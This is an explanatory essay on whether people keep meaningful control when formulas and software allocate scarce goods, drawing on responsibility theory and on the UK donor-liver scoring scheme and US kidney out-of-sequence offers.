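# Whether people remain in control when automated systems allocate organs, food, energy and public services

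## What it means to control an allocation

Public authorities and charities give out such things as donor organs, food rations, cash grants, hours of home care and discounts on electricity. There is seldom enough for everyone who asks, so somebody has to choose among the applicants. Over the past few decades, administrations have handed more and more of that work to formulas, databases and, lately, AI systems. Legislators still write the criteria, officials confirm results, applicants complain and courts intervene. But these roles may not give any of them control over who receives what, and philosophers, lawyers and engineers have not agreed on what "control" should mean here.

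Marta, an invented applicant, asks her city for help with the rent. The city has money for 400 grants, and 1,000 people have applied. Its software gives each of them up to 100 points for low income, children at home and arrears, then ranks them by score. The 400th applicant has 60 points and Marta has 52. She would have 67 if a payroll database didn't still list a job she lost in the spring. A caseworker opens her file, sees 52 and clicks "confirm", and the refusal goes out.

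Several people contributed to Marta's refusal, but none of them decided that a woman without a job should go without help. The caseworker took the last step, but she chose neither the points nor the data. The councillors who chose the points have never heard of Marta. An engineer linked the software to the payroll database, and Marta's former employer forgot to report that she had left. The city's residents, including Marta, elected the councillors.

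The rent grant in Marta's case is a public good in the loose sense of a good or service that a public or charitable body distributes by rule. Economists use the term more narrowly, for things like street lighting, which nobody can be kept from using and which one person's use does not diminish. *Local Justice and the Algorithmic Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources* (Das, 2022) uses a category close to the loose sense, covering resources that are scarce, that society controls or regulates, and for which society has decided that a market would be inappropriate. That decision varies from place to place, and Iran, for example, has a market in kidneys.

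### Three points of control

People can control an automated allocation at three points. They can set the allocation rule, meaning the criteria and weights that determine who gets what. They can make the case decision, which applies the rule to one person. They can also make a correction, which is any later step that reverses a case decision or changes the rule, such as an appeal, an audit or a court order.

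Much of the moral choice in an allocation lies in choosing the rule. Das takes from the political theorist Jon Elster three principles for allocating by people's welfare: give to whoever is worst off now, to whoever will be best off afterwards, or to whoever gains most. Suppose a council has one grant to give, and welfare runs from 0 to 100. The grant would lift Ana from 10 to 20, Ben from 40 to 80 and Carl from 75 to 90. Under the first principle it goes to Ana, under the second to Carl and under the third to Ben. Institutions somewhere use each of these principles, alongside lotteries, queues and quotas, and Das denies that any one of them is best everywhere. Software can predict the six welfare figures, perhaps better than a caseworker can, but those predictions don't establish which principle the council should adopt. Once it has adopted one, the figures determine who gets the grant.

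A designer can deliberately assign some of these points to people and another to the machine. In *AllotNet* (2026), a proposal for humanitarian aid, a model scores households and builds a queue, while people set the model's parameters, judge the cases and can veto. The machine "may not reject anyone on its own". People can read the model's weights directly, so they can also ask why a household is where it is in the queue. The model's validation used a synthetic population, so it doesn't show how aid workers would behave with a real queue, and *AllotNet* does not treat human oversight as a guarantee. If the aid runs out before the reviewers reach the end of the queue, a household near the bottom also goes without, even though no person or machine has rejected it.

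### Moral agency and two causal links

Moral agency is the capacity to recognise moral reasons, act on them and answer for the act. Marta's caseworker has that capacity, but it is doubtful whether her job leaves her any room to use it on Marta's file. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) lists three conditions on which most accounts of responsibility agree: the person had a causal connection to the outcome, could know the likely consequences, and was free to act otherwise. The caseworker could not see from the total that the payroll entry was out of date. Her freedom to act otherwise depends on whether her manager tolerates an override, a decision to depart from what the software computed.

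Most philosophers, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, deny that present computers are moral agents in a sense that would make them responsible. They would therefore not hold the software responsible for refusing Marta. Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders have proposed that an artificial agent can be accountable without being responsible, much as people correct a dog that has done damage. Critics reply that this turns attention away from the people who build and deploy the agent. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (Schmitz and Bryson, 2025) adds that a bureaucracy keeps its members to their duties with rewards and penalties, which only work on someone who minds losing a promotion. The city can repair or delete the software, but Marta would still have no one who answers to her.

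Agency would matter little if nothing people did changed the result. A person has a causal link to an outcome if the outcome would, or might, have been different had she acted differently. Experimenters can try to measure how large a difference she makes. An allocation can have two such links, one from officials to outcomes and another from recipients and citizens to outcomes.

Either can survive without the other. Suppose Marta's city lets caseworkers override any score, and they do so in one case out of five, but it publishes nothing, shows applicants no files and hears no appeals. The officials' choices change who gets a grant. Once Marta has sent in her form, nothing that she or her neighbours do makes any difference. Now suppose that the next city has dismissed its caseworkers, and the software sends out the letters unaided. Applicants there can correct their own records and get a new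 score the same day, and a residents' assembly votes each year on the points. No official touches a case, yet Marta could correct one line, rise from 52 points to 67 and have her grant. (With 400 grants and no more, the applicant in last place would lose his. Corrections in a system of scarce goods usually have a cost of this kind, and it falls on someone who did nothing wrong.)

The citizens' link can also formally exist but fail in practice. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) treats the public as a principal, the economist's term for a party that delegates a task, and the agency as its agent. The agency knows which design compromises it made, but outsiders cannot reliably observe them, so the agency has room to shirk or conceal. Marta's neighbours can vote the council out, but if nobody outside city hall knows about the payroll database, they have no reason to.

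### Tracking and tracing

A person can help cause an outcome without controlling it. The letter would not have gone out that day if the caseworker had not clicked, but that alone did not give her control. Campaigners against autonomous weapons faced the same problem in the early 2010s. *Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems* (Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues, 2024) recounts that the British organisation Article 36 began pressing for "meaningful human control" over individual attacks in 2013. The word "meaningful" was meant to exclude a soldier who presses a button because an instruction appears on a screen. Many governments liked the phrase, though nobody had said exactly what it required.

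*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gives the most influential answer, which is meant to apply beyond weapons. It starts from a theory of ordinary responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that people can be responsible for what they do even if their actions have causes like any other event. The process that leads to the action has to be responsive to reasons, meaning that in a sufficiently broad range of circumstances the person would recognise a strong reason to act differently and act on it. An agoraphobic who sees someone in need of rescue in the street and knows he should help, but cannot leave the house, lacks control in this sense. The process also has to be the person's own. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin has chosen that method, so she cannot blame the coin for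 the result.

Fischer and Ravizza had in mind processes inside one person's head. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven let the process include machines and other people, and they turn responsiveness to reasons into a condition that they call tracking: the system must respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, however many devices and layers of software lie in between. The word comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, on which a person knows a thing only if her belief would have been different had the facts been different. If the reason for Marta's grant scheme is to help people who cannot pay their rent, tracking requires two conditionals to hold:

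- if an applicant were poor enough, the system would rank her as poor enough;
- if she were not, it would not.

Marta is poor enough, but the system ranks her as though she were not because it relies on her payroll entry, which usually matches a person's income but doesn't match hers. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but actually detected snow in the background, so it failed when someone showed it a husky in the snow.

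One stale record does not show whether the city's system tracks need in general. The two philosophers allow for a threshold of reliability, which people have to set for each purpose. The pattern of the errors probably matters more than their number. Ten stale records scattered at random among 1,000 applicants are a minor problem. But if records go stale whenever someone loses a job, the system fails just when people start to need it, and a low overall error rate would hide that. Tracking also depends on what the staff know. An experienced caseworker who knows that payroll data lags by some months might telephone Marta before clicking, while a new caseworker unaware of the lag would have no reason to call.

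The tracing condition develops the requirement that the process be one's own. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the time of the accident, but his responsibility traces back to his decision to drink. For a system that involves many people, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require at least one person, somewhere in its design or use, who can understand both the system's capabilities and possible effects and that others may justly blame her for those effects. In Marta's city, there may well be no such person. The engineer knows that the payroll data lags but assumes that caseworkers check it. The caseworker accepts that refusals are her responsibility but believes the data is current. If the councillors didn't know about the lag either, the refusal can't be traced to anyone, even though people were involved at every stage.

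Better training for the caseworker would fix this, and so would showing the date of the payroll entry on her screen. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that anyone who works with such a system has a duty to check whether it lets them do what they ought to do, and that designers have a matching duty not to make this check unduly hard. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, add that people should be held responsible in proportion to their ability and authority to control the system. On that principle, a city that forbids overrides cannot fairly let the caseworker take the blame.

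Controlling an allocation does not make it just. Suppose the councillors know about the lag and keep it because wrongful refusals save money. The system then responds to their reasons and the outcome traces back to them, so they are in control and culpable. An allocation can also turn out well without such control. In *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations*, Loi and Spielkamp (2021) imagine a company's chief executive who builds sounder principles into a government's software than the government had asked for. The administration does not understand the software's logic, and the community is better off for it. In their view, accountability to the governed is part of democratic self-government, so good results do not make up for a lack of it.

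The main criticism of the account concerns whose reasons a system has to track. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge that their definition does not settle this. The reasons must belong to human beings, but whether those are operators, designers, legislators or others in the chain has to be decided case by case. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, who set out to turn the theory into engineering practice, immediately faced the question of how a designer identifies the relevant human in a given circumstance. They sensibly propose that designers list the people, reasons and situations in advance, but somebody still has to decide what to include.

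In Marta's case, whether people are in control depends on whose reasons the system must respond to. The city treasurer wants the scheme to stop at 400 grants, and the system responds to that perfectly. The caseworker's reason for giving a grant is present hardship, and the system responds to that badly. Marta and the applicant in 400th place have reasons too. "Reasons" can also mean either what actually moves people or what really counts in favour of acting. A caseworker who trusts the database is moved by the belief that Marta has a wage. She has none, which is a reason to help her whether or not anyone at city hall knows it. A system that faithfully followed the caseworker's beliefs would repeat the mistake.

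Democratic theory offers a partial answer for public bodies. Schmitz and Bryson want every chain of responsibility in an administration to end with elected representatives, which would make the legislature's reasons the ones to track. That works tolerably well where the law is specific, but less well for a charity, which has no legislature behind it, or where most voters would be content to see applicants like Marta get less. Tracking is best read as a test that can be applied only after someone has said, and defended, whose reasons the allocation is meant to serve.

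### Responsibility gaps and many hands

The worry that such accounts address is older than the phrase "meaningful human control". In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the computer scientist Andreas Matthias argued that the usual way of assigning blame fails for learning machines. Normally the operator is responsible for a machine that runs as the manufacturer specified, and the manufacturer is responsible if it does not. The manual in effect transfers control from the manufacturer to the operator. But a lift that keeps adjusting itself to the traffic in an office tower might one day strand an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that she misses an important meeting. The operator gave no wrong command, and the manufacturer could not have predicted what the lift would learn. A harm like this, over which nobody had enough control to be fairly held responsible, is a responsibility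 gap.

Marta's refusal is not a gap of this kind, because her city uses a table of points, and Matthias himself notes that people can inspect and correct systems that store their knowledge as explicit rules. His argument applies to learned models, whose information is spread across numerical weights that no one can read as a list, and most strongly to models that keep learning while in use. A city that trains a model once, freezes it and tests it on last year's applicants knows more about its system than the lift's manufacturer did. A council that can choose between a model and a table of points can also do without learning machines, although Matthias thought this was unrealistic for society. If the council picks the model knowing that it cannot explain the results, people can trace later harms to that choice. Philosophers still dispute whether true gaps exist.

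Marta's case does show the problem of many hands, which is the difficulty of determining who was responsible for what when many people contribute to an outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. Software errors, inadequate testing, a bad interface, exaggerated claims of reliability and poor follow-up of accident reports all played a part, and the investigators Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner found it hard to blame a single person. The problem differs from a responsibility gap, in which no one had enough control, because several people had some control and could have acted differently, so responsibility exists but is hard to assign.

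It also leaves the affected person asking the wrong official. Loi and Spielkamp describe a personnel officer who ranks candidates with software that is unsuited to the post. She was poorly trained, her managers encourage her to use the tool, and she has no time for anything else. If a rejected candidate asks for reasons, she can answer truthfully but cannot explain the ranking, because she does not know how the software produced it. The managers who set her deadlines owe the candidate no explanation. People can therefore have a right to an answer from the last person in the chain and still not learn why they were rejected.

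### What automation adds

Most of this would have been familiar in a paper-based office. Max Weber compared the fully developed bureaucracy to a machine. In a passage that Schmitz and Bryson cite, his ideal officials carried out an order "exactly as if the order agreed with their own convictions". Officials gave up discretion in return for secure careers and little blame for decisions that followed the rules. Schmitz and Bryson call an arrangement in which responsibility disappears an "ethics sink", and argue that it results from design decisions about technology and institutions, which people could have made differently. Loi and Spielkamp also say that the accountability problems they describe are not unique to AI.

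Discretion was not always better, either. In Seattle in the 1960s, a committee decided case by case which patients would have access to dialysis. Das reports from a later account that its members relied heavily on ideas of social worth, weighted towards economic status, that reflected their own biases. The members were moral agents with a strong causal link to the outcome, but patients had almost no way to hold them to a rule.

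Automation does change the conditions, though, most obviously by increasing the scale of errors. An outdated database harms everyone whose entry is wrong, on the same day and in the same way, rather than only the people whose files one careless caseworker handles. A repair can reach just as many people, if somebody notices the error. Less obviously, using a single program in every office removes the differences between officials. Schmitz and Bryson draw on Bernardo Zacka's argument that an administration stays stable partly because its officials differ in moral temperament, so that one questions an instruction that another would let pass.

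Speed and opacity both reduce the value of having a person present. Abbink and colleagues point out that some systems handle more data, faster, than anyone can monitor, and that even their designers can find deep neural networks hard to understand. They also warn against overrating human control, since machines can be quicker and more accurate than people and lack certain human weaknesses. Digital systems could make an administration easier to inspect than paper did by recording each step, but Schmitz and Bryson caution that the technology does not guarantee that these records exist or stay unaltered. A public body has to ask for such records when it buys the system.

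Finally, fewer officials can decide anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, following Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis, describes a shift from street-level bureaucrats, who meet citizens and apply the rules to them, to system-level bureaucrats, the managers and computer experts who convert the law into decision trees. This has happened in several countries with student loans, social benefits, tax returns and speeding tickets. Officials now affect outcomes by setting the rules instead of deciding cases, and fewer people do this work, rarely seeing the individuals affected. Marta can still find somebody at the counter who can read her the score of 52, but that person can't change it.

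## Donor livers in the United Kingdom: ranking by formula

When someone in the United Kingdom dies and leaves a usable liver, a formula often determines which patient is offered it first. NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs organ donation in the country, introduced the formula on 20 March 2018 as part of its National Liver Offering Scheme. Before that, a liver went to the transplant centre that served the donor's area, and the centre ranked its own patients by estimated need (Allen, Taylor and colleagues, *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, 2024). The scheme moved most of that choice to a committee, which makes its decisions years before it can know which patients they will affect. The committee's members may still control where the livers go, since they wrote the rule.

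### From donor to offer

NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), the policy in force since October 2025, sets out how donor livers are offered. A hospital telephones the donor's details to a national office called Hub Operations. If the donor was declared dead by brain-stem criteria, the Hub offers the liver first to "super-urgent" patients, who may have only days to live. It then offers the liver to children with a rare liver cancer and to a few other priority groups, followed by patients who need a liver together with another organ. If surgeons can split the liver, the Hub offers the left part to children and small adults.

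The remaining livers go to the elective list, mostly adults whose disease is serious but progresses more slowly. The software chooses between two groups at random, with a 90% chance of picking patients who have chronic liver disease or liver cancer and a 10% chance of picking those with less common conditions. The committee set these odds to match each group's share of new registrations. The software ranks the smaller group by waiting time. For the larger group, it excludes anyone whose weight differs from the donor's by more than 20 kilograms, applies the blood-group rules and ranks the rest by their Transplant Benefit Score.

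The Hub then offers the liver to the patient at the top of the list, and her centre has 45 minutes to answer. Her surgeon may decline the organ because it looks too risky for her, but he cannot accept it for another patient at the centre instead. After a refusal, the liver moves down the list in order. Refusals are common. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, of October 2025, reports a median of two named offers for each donor and a maximum of 18. One patient received 34 offers. There were 2,006 livers that every centre turned down in the normal sequence, and surgeons transplanted 777 of them after the Hub had offered them more widely.

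Livers from donors who die when their circulation stops are still allocated the old way, with the local centre getting them first and choosing the recipient. These livers carry a higher risk of failure and account for about a quarter of the 6,623 transplants since the scheme began. The same surgeons therefore still choose between patients for some livers but not for others.

### How the score works

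The Transplant Benefit Score is a subtraction:

score = expected time alive with this liver − expected time alive on the waiting list

Both terms count only the next five years, according to *National Liver Offering Scheme*, a November 2021 methods paper from NHS Blood and Transplant. The formula uses 16 facts about the patient, including age, several blood results and whether the patient needs dialysis or other kidney support. It also uses six facts about the donor, such as age and diabetes, so a patient's score varies from liver to liver.

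To forecast survival on the waiting list, the statisticians used 8,393 adult registrations from 2006 to 2016 and measured the time until each patient died or became too ill for a transplant. Their method, Cox regression, starts from a baseline curve showing the share of typical patients still alive at each date, then raises or lowers the risk of death according to a particular patient's record.

Most patients leave the waiting list by getting a liver. Doctors used to give livers to the sickest first, so the patients most likely to die disappeared from the data shortly before they would have died, and waiting looked safer than it was. The first version of the model corrected for this by giving more weight to similar patients who had stayed on the list.

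The forecast of survival after a transplant is based on 6,261 operations in the same period. For each forecast, the statisticians fitted one model to patients with cancer and another to everyone else. All four models are conventional regressions whose coefficients a specialist can read, so they are not the learning machines that worried Matthias.

The five-year limit has large consequences. Suppose one liver suits two patients. Ruth, 62, would live one year without it and 12 with it. Imran, 27, would live three years without it and 35 with it. Real forecasts are probabilities, but fixed survival times keep the arithmetic simple.

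| Years counted | Ruth's gain | Imran's gain | First offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 − 1 = 4 | 5 − 3 = 2 | Ruth |
| 10 | 10 − 1 = 9 | 10 − 3 = 7 | Ruth |
| 14 | 12 − 1 = 11 | 14 − 3 = 11 | tie |
| 20 | 12 − 1 = 11 | 20 − 3 = 17 | Imran |
| whole life | 12 − 1 = 11 | 35 − 3 = 32 | Imran |

Both would survive the five years with the liver, so their ranking depends only on how long they would survive without it. Imran ranks lower because he is less likely to die soon. Counting ten years instead of five would not change the order, which reverses only when the formula counts more than 14 years, well after Ruth's death.

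The short horizon is partly defensible, because Ruth will be dead in a year without this liver, whereas Imran has three years in which another may turn up, a chance the score doesn't count. But if patients like Ruth keep joining the list, Imran may keep losing to them until he is as ill as they are. Somebody has to weigh these considerations, and it seems that nobody did when choosing five years. According to Narayanan, Wang and colleagues, in *Does the UK’s liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, the developers chose it because five years of data were readily available and longer-term data were not.

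### Fewer deaths, older recipients

The best evidence for the scheme comes from people who helped build and run it. Allen and colleagues fitted the two survival models to the national transplant registry and simulated liver allocation for a separate set of patients. They compared ranking patients by predicted survival on the list, by predicted survival after transplant, and by the difference between the two, and judged that ranking by the difference gave the best results for deaths and years of life. They also compared registry data from before and after the launch. In the scheme's first two years, deaths on the waiting list fell (p < 0.0001), patients lived longer from the day they joined the list (p = 0.005), and survival after transplant did not get worse.

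Those p-values make chance an unlikely explanation for the improvement, but they do not measure how much of it came from the formula. National sharing of livers began on the same day, and Narayanan and colleagues suspect that this may account for some of the improvement, because livers could now reach very ill patients in regions that had been short of them. The improvement has also been unsteady. In the three years before the scheme, 10% to 11% of adults died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. Since then, the figure has ranged from 6% to 12%, according to the NHS Blood and Transplant review. The later figures are hard to interpret because the pandemic disrupted some of those years.

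The effect on younger adults is clearer. Researchers ran the formula on the records of patients with chronic liver disease assessed in Edinburgh between 2002 and 2023, adding synthetic data to represent the wider population. Of these patients, 1,808 had complete records and were ill enough to join the waiting list. Those aged 60 or over were no sicker on three standard measures than those aged 25 to 49, but their median score was 1,317 days, compared with 706 for the younger group. Almost all of that difference came from predicted survival without a transplant, which was 263 days for the older patients and 861 for the younger ones. Predicted survival after a transplant was nearly the same for both groups (1,599 and 1,573 days).

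Although the score is named after benefit, it ranks people mostly by need. Its stated aim is to help whoever gains most, but in practice it comes closer to another of the three principles that Das takes from Elster, helping whoever is worst off now. The Edinburgh figures are modelled scores, not counts of actual offers, but waiting times support the same conclusion. TechInformed's *Calls to tweak NHS liver transplant algorithm following longer waits* cites BBC figures showing that before 2018, patients aged 26 to 39 waited about 40 days longer on average than those over 60. The article gives the later gap as 156 days in one place and more than 200 in another.

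Some critics have overstated the disadvantage to younger patients. A liver specialist in Birmingham told the *Financial Times* in 2023 that nobody under 45 could score high enough for priority, however ill. NHS Blood and Transplant replied that over three financial years 133 people aged 17 to 39 had received livers because they ranked first on the score. Another 285 in that age group had received livers by other routes, so the score accounted for about a third of the group's transplants. One benefit of the shift towards older patients was that death rates on the waiting list became roughly equal across age groups.

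Patients with cancer fared worst at first. They made up 21% of the list in 2018–19 but received 12% of the transplants. In a results paper that accompanied the methods paper, NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme*, the statisticians applied 14 versions of the formula to that year's 559 livers and 1,194 registrations. The version then in use would have ranked a cancer patient first for only 26 livers. The problem was in the baseline curves. Few patients wait longer than two years, so the later part of each curve depended on very few deaths and shifted with the registration year the statisticians took as typical.

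Two of the 14 versions differ only in the baseline year. A cancer patient came first for 15 livers when the baseline was the earliest year, and for 116 when it was the latest. Few people other than statisticians would recognise the choice of baseline year as a decision about who gets a transplant, but it affected cancer patients far more than most changes that a committee might debate openly.

The replacement went into use on 4 October 2022, with baseline curves taken from published survival studies. The working group that recommended it had rejected versions that put cancer patients first too rarely or more often than their share of the list. In the simulations, the new formula put them first for 82 livers. It produced about as many deaths or removals as the old one (48 against 49), but fewer patient-years (3,886 against 4,086). The group in effect made a moral choice, and a defensible one,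 to give up about 5% of the estimated years of life in order to share livers more fairly between diseases.

The simulations also gave people in their sixties 43% of transplants, compared with the 37% they had actually received. Narayanan and colleagues wonder whether the developers had failed to recognise how severe the age bias was. The results paper shows that the developers had at least noticed a shift towards older patients, which they attributed to the higher age of patients with cancer and accepted.

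The argument reached *The Lancet* in March 2023, when *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* (Attia, Rowe and Harrison, 2023) called for more transparency. According to Narayanan and colleagues, the criticism was that the model expected a patient with cancer to survive longer on the list than an otherwise identical patient without it. In July, *UK liver transplantation allocation algorithm* (Prasad, Hakeem and colleagues, 2023) defended the score. A reader's comment on the essay by Narayanan and colleagues summarises the defence as being that young patients with cancer tend to have more stable livers and do badly after an early transplant, because the cancer returns, and that deaths on the list had fallen. Stutchfield, Attia and colleagues (2023) replied for the critics in the same issue, under the same title.

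Both sides can be right, because a formula can lower deaths overall while scoring one group inaccurately. The defenders' point about stable livers explains why cancer patients might wait longer, but not why a cancer diagnosis should improve the forecast for someone whose other results stay the same. The dispute also had insiders on both sides, since Ian Rowe, one of the critics, and Varuna Aluvihare, one of the defenders, had both sat on the working group that revised the score.

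### Who can change the ranking

The Liver Advisory Group and a clinical committee hold formal power over the rule. The group draws up the policy for NHS Blood and Transplant, and the committee approves it. Six transplant doctors and two statisticians made up the working group on the 2022 revision. Patient groups discuss the principles with the advisory group at annual meetings. In 2015, three years before the launch, one patient group warned that the cap "in effect diminishes the benefits for younger patients".

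The people in charge can act quickly when they choose to. In 2019, an update to the software for kidneys and pancreases introduced an untested change into the liver scheme, which altered how many patients appeared as named candidates. Staff removed the change after eight days. In March 2020, at the start of the pandemic, the agency's medical team and the advisory group's chair let centres consider any patient for a liver, and named offers stopped until July. In 2021, the policy added a priority route that places patients whose chronic disease suddenly turns into liver failure ahead of the scored list.

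Revising the score took much longer. The advisory group set up its working group in November 2019, after concerns about how few offers cancer patients were getting. The new estimates took effect almost three years later. In May 2023 the agency set one factor, whether the patient was in hospital, to zero in the model for patients without cancer. The October 2025 policy still ranks by the same subtraction and lists age among its inputs. Its amendments concern which livers surgeons should split and how many a centre may accept at once.

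NHS Blood and Transplant's policy on who may join the list, *Liver Transplantation* (2021), also lets doctors appeal to a National Appeals Panel for a patient who falls outside the usual criteria. Each of the six other transplant centres has a vote, and an appeal needs four votes to succeed. In urgent cases the centres must answer within 12 hours. Between 2011 and 2020 the panel received 149 appeals and approved 128. Of the 118 adults it approved, 95 got a transplant. Among the other 23, most of those whose outcome is known became too ill while they waited.

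The panel's approval puts a patient on the list but does not move her up it. The allocation policy mentions mechanisms for exceptional cases. However, Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis whose story the *Financial Times* reported, found no way to appeal her score or for her doctors to override it. She had learned of the formula by accident, and her liver doctors knew little about it.

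### Whether control of the rule is enough

The case that people keep enough control by setting the rule is stronger than it may sound. A parliament controls taxation without reading anyone's tax return. The advisory group can study thousands of past patients and compare 14 versions of a formula, whereas a surgeon who gets a call at night has 45 minutes. Surgeons also owe loyalty to their own patients, and if each of them could move a patient up the list, places would go to the patients with the most persistent surgeons. The dialysis committee in Seattle, which had no rule to follow, chose patients partly by their perceived social worth.

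The history of the score supports this view only in part. The advisory group meant to rank patients by benefit but ended up ranking them largely by need. The score also passed over patients with cancer, which the group hadn't intended. People who can't foresee what their rule will do control its effects only if they monitor them and can respond. By that standard the group had some control, because it had a monitoring committee from the beginning, and the committee noticed the problem in the results.

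But the correction came too late for most of the patients it concerned. Nearly all patients get a transplant, die or leave the list within two years of joining. Someone with liver cancer who joined in November 2019, when the working group began, had very probably had one of these outcomes before October 2022. The advisory group controlled the general pattern of allocation but did nothing for that patient. Neither she nor her surgeon could ask anyone to review her rank.

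Speed cannot fully explain this, because the appeals panel already judges unusual patients within 12 hours, and a similar body could grant priority before a liver becomes available. It would need strict limits, because doctors would have reason to call every patient exceptional. The existing system receives about 15 appeals a year, compared with roughly a thousand elective registrations, which suggests that such restraint is possible.

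Whose reasons the rule follows also matters, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven left that open in their account of tracking. In 2015 the patient group pointed to the years of life lost and to the careers and families that young people had yet to begin. None of this can affect the formula's ranking, because the formula covers only five years. The developers may have had good grounds to disagree, but a shortage of data doesn't answer a moral objection. Narayanan and colleagues fear that formulas give too much weight to whatever is easy to calculate, and they want the underlying ethics settled democratically. They would correct the bias by collecting better data or by requiring the ages of recipients to match a distribution that society has chosen. They are less keen on deleting age from the inputs, which they think is easier to defend to the public but usually ineffective.

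### The clinician and the planner

Suppose the formula ranks Ruth ahead of Imran. That ranking could match the choice their doctor would have made with both of them in front of her, or the choice an official would have made with hundreds of livers to distribute that year. In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* (2022), the philosopher Johanna Thoma calls the general difficulty the moral proxy problem. An artificial agent that cannot bear responsibility acts on behalf of human beings, but it is often unclear which ones. Thoma distinguishes low-level agents, who would otherwise have faced the single choice, from high-level agents such as designers and regulators, who can settle many choices at once.

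The difference matters most when outcomes are uncertain. In Thoma's example, a rescue centre can send its team to one accident, where it will certainly save one person, or to another, where it has a 50% chance of saving three people and a 50% chance of saving nobody. The second option saves 1.5 people on average. Many people would still choose the certain rescue, and Thoma finds nothing irrational or immoral in that. But if a designer sets one policy for 100 such days, always taking the gamble saves 150 people on average, compared with 100 for the certain option, and the chance that it saves fewer than 100 is below 0.5%. The designer therefore has good reason to ignore risk, even though a coordinator making a single choice may reasonably be cautious.

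Thoma does not discuss livers, but the Transplant Benefit Score clearly follows the planner's approach. It compares expected survival times, so it treats a certain gain of two years as equal to an even chance of gaining four years or none. A doctor with two patients might well prefer the certain gain.

Thoma sees problems with both answers. Acting for the low-level agent respects reasonable disagreement about risk, but the total result will almost certainly be worse. Acting for the high-level agent gives a better total result but imposes choices that the people close to the case would reject. She also doubts that the two levels can simply share responsibility, because it seems unfair to blame someone for a choice that made sense only from another person's position. On that reasoning, the advisory group, whose members Imran is unlikely ever to meet, should answer for Imran's place on the list,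 and the surgeon should not.

Some philosophers have proposed that owners of self-driving cars, one of Thoma's main examples, choose their own car's ethical settings. Individual settings could not be used to rank patients, because one liver cannot be allocated according to two people's different settings. Individual choice can work for accepting a liver, because a cautious surgeon may refuse a risky one and leave it for the next patient. The British scheme divides the decisions in roughly this way, with planners deciding the order of patients and the surgeon deciding whether a particular liver is good enough for a particular patient.

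Giving the ranking to planners is therefore reasonable, but Thoma's argument for their indifference to risk assumes that the risks are independent, as in her example of 100 rescues, where good and bad luck even out. That assumption does not cover the score's five-year cap, which works against younger adults with every liver, however many livers are allocated. To defend the cap, the planners would need a different argument, perhaps that death rates on the list are now similar at all ages, and they would have to make it to the patients who wait longer because of the cap.

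## Donor kidneys in the United States: departures from the computed order

American staff who place donor kidneys can, in practice, depart from the computed list. If they think that following it would waste a kidney, they skip patients and offer it elsewhere. In 2024, more than a fifth of transplanted kidneys from deceased donors went to someone out of order. British surgeons have much less freedom with livers, since a surgeon who turns one down for a named patient cannot give it to another of his patients instead. American staff override the software thousands of times a year, and patients may have less control as a result, although critics of automation usually worry that officials defer to software too much.

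### How a kidney moves down the list

About 90,000 people in the United States wait each year for a kidney from a deceased donor. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) sets the national rules for who gets one. When a donor becomes available, software applies those rules and produces a ranked list of patients, called the match run, for that donor's kidneys. The list leaves out patients who are incompatible and those whose transplant centres have said in advance that they would refuse such an organ. *Expedited Transplant Allocation Using a Paired Kidney Cohort* (Yu, Husain and colleagues, 2026) reports that waiting time counts most towards a patient's position. Children, patients who live near the donor and patients whose antibodies rule out many donors also get priority.

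The ranking also depends on the donor. The Kidney Donor Profile Index runs from 0% to 100%, and kidneys with low scores are expected to last longer. Younger candidates have priority for those kidneys.

One of 56 organ procurement organisations then offers the kidney to each patient in turn through the patient's transplant centre, where a surgeon accepts or declines. Some offers go out before the kidney is removed from the donor. After removal, it deteriorates in cold storage while surgeons decide. Ashlagi and Roth (2026), in *Out of Sequence Offers*, report that refusals because of time in cold storage rise markedly four hours after removal. By then, offers of a kidney at risk of going unused have reached, on average, fewer than 17 of the country's more than 200 transplant centres.

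The order of the list also doesn't change when people learn more about a kidney. If a biopsy shows that a young donor's kidney is in poor condition, the organisation still has to offer it first to the young candidates who have priority for good kidneys. Many of them can reasonably wait for a better one, so their surgeons decline, and the kidney deteriorates in the meantime. In March 2021 the OPTN replaced local donation areas with circles of 250 nautical miles to reduce geographic inequality, but this complicated the process because organisations had to make more offers to more centres.

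### Skipping patients

Staff at the procurement organisation leave the sequence by entering a bypass code beside each patient they skip. Code 863, the most common, means they are trying to place the kidney quickly. Code 799 means "other" and comes with a box for typing a reason. Staff often then make an "open offer" to a centre they expect to accept, and the centre chooses which of its patients gets the kidney. Centres higher up the list may never learn that a kidney was available for one of their patients.

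Yu and colleagues looked for these codes in the national registry's records of kidneys transplanted from 2020 to 2024. They counted a kidney as out of sequence if a bypass code appeared higher on the list than the patient who received it. If the first code was at position 100, for example, a kidney that went to patient 150 was out of sequence. By this definition, out-of-sequence transplants rose from about 330 in 2020 to 4,595 in 2024, when they made up 22.6% of kidney transplants from deceased donors.

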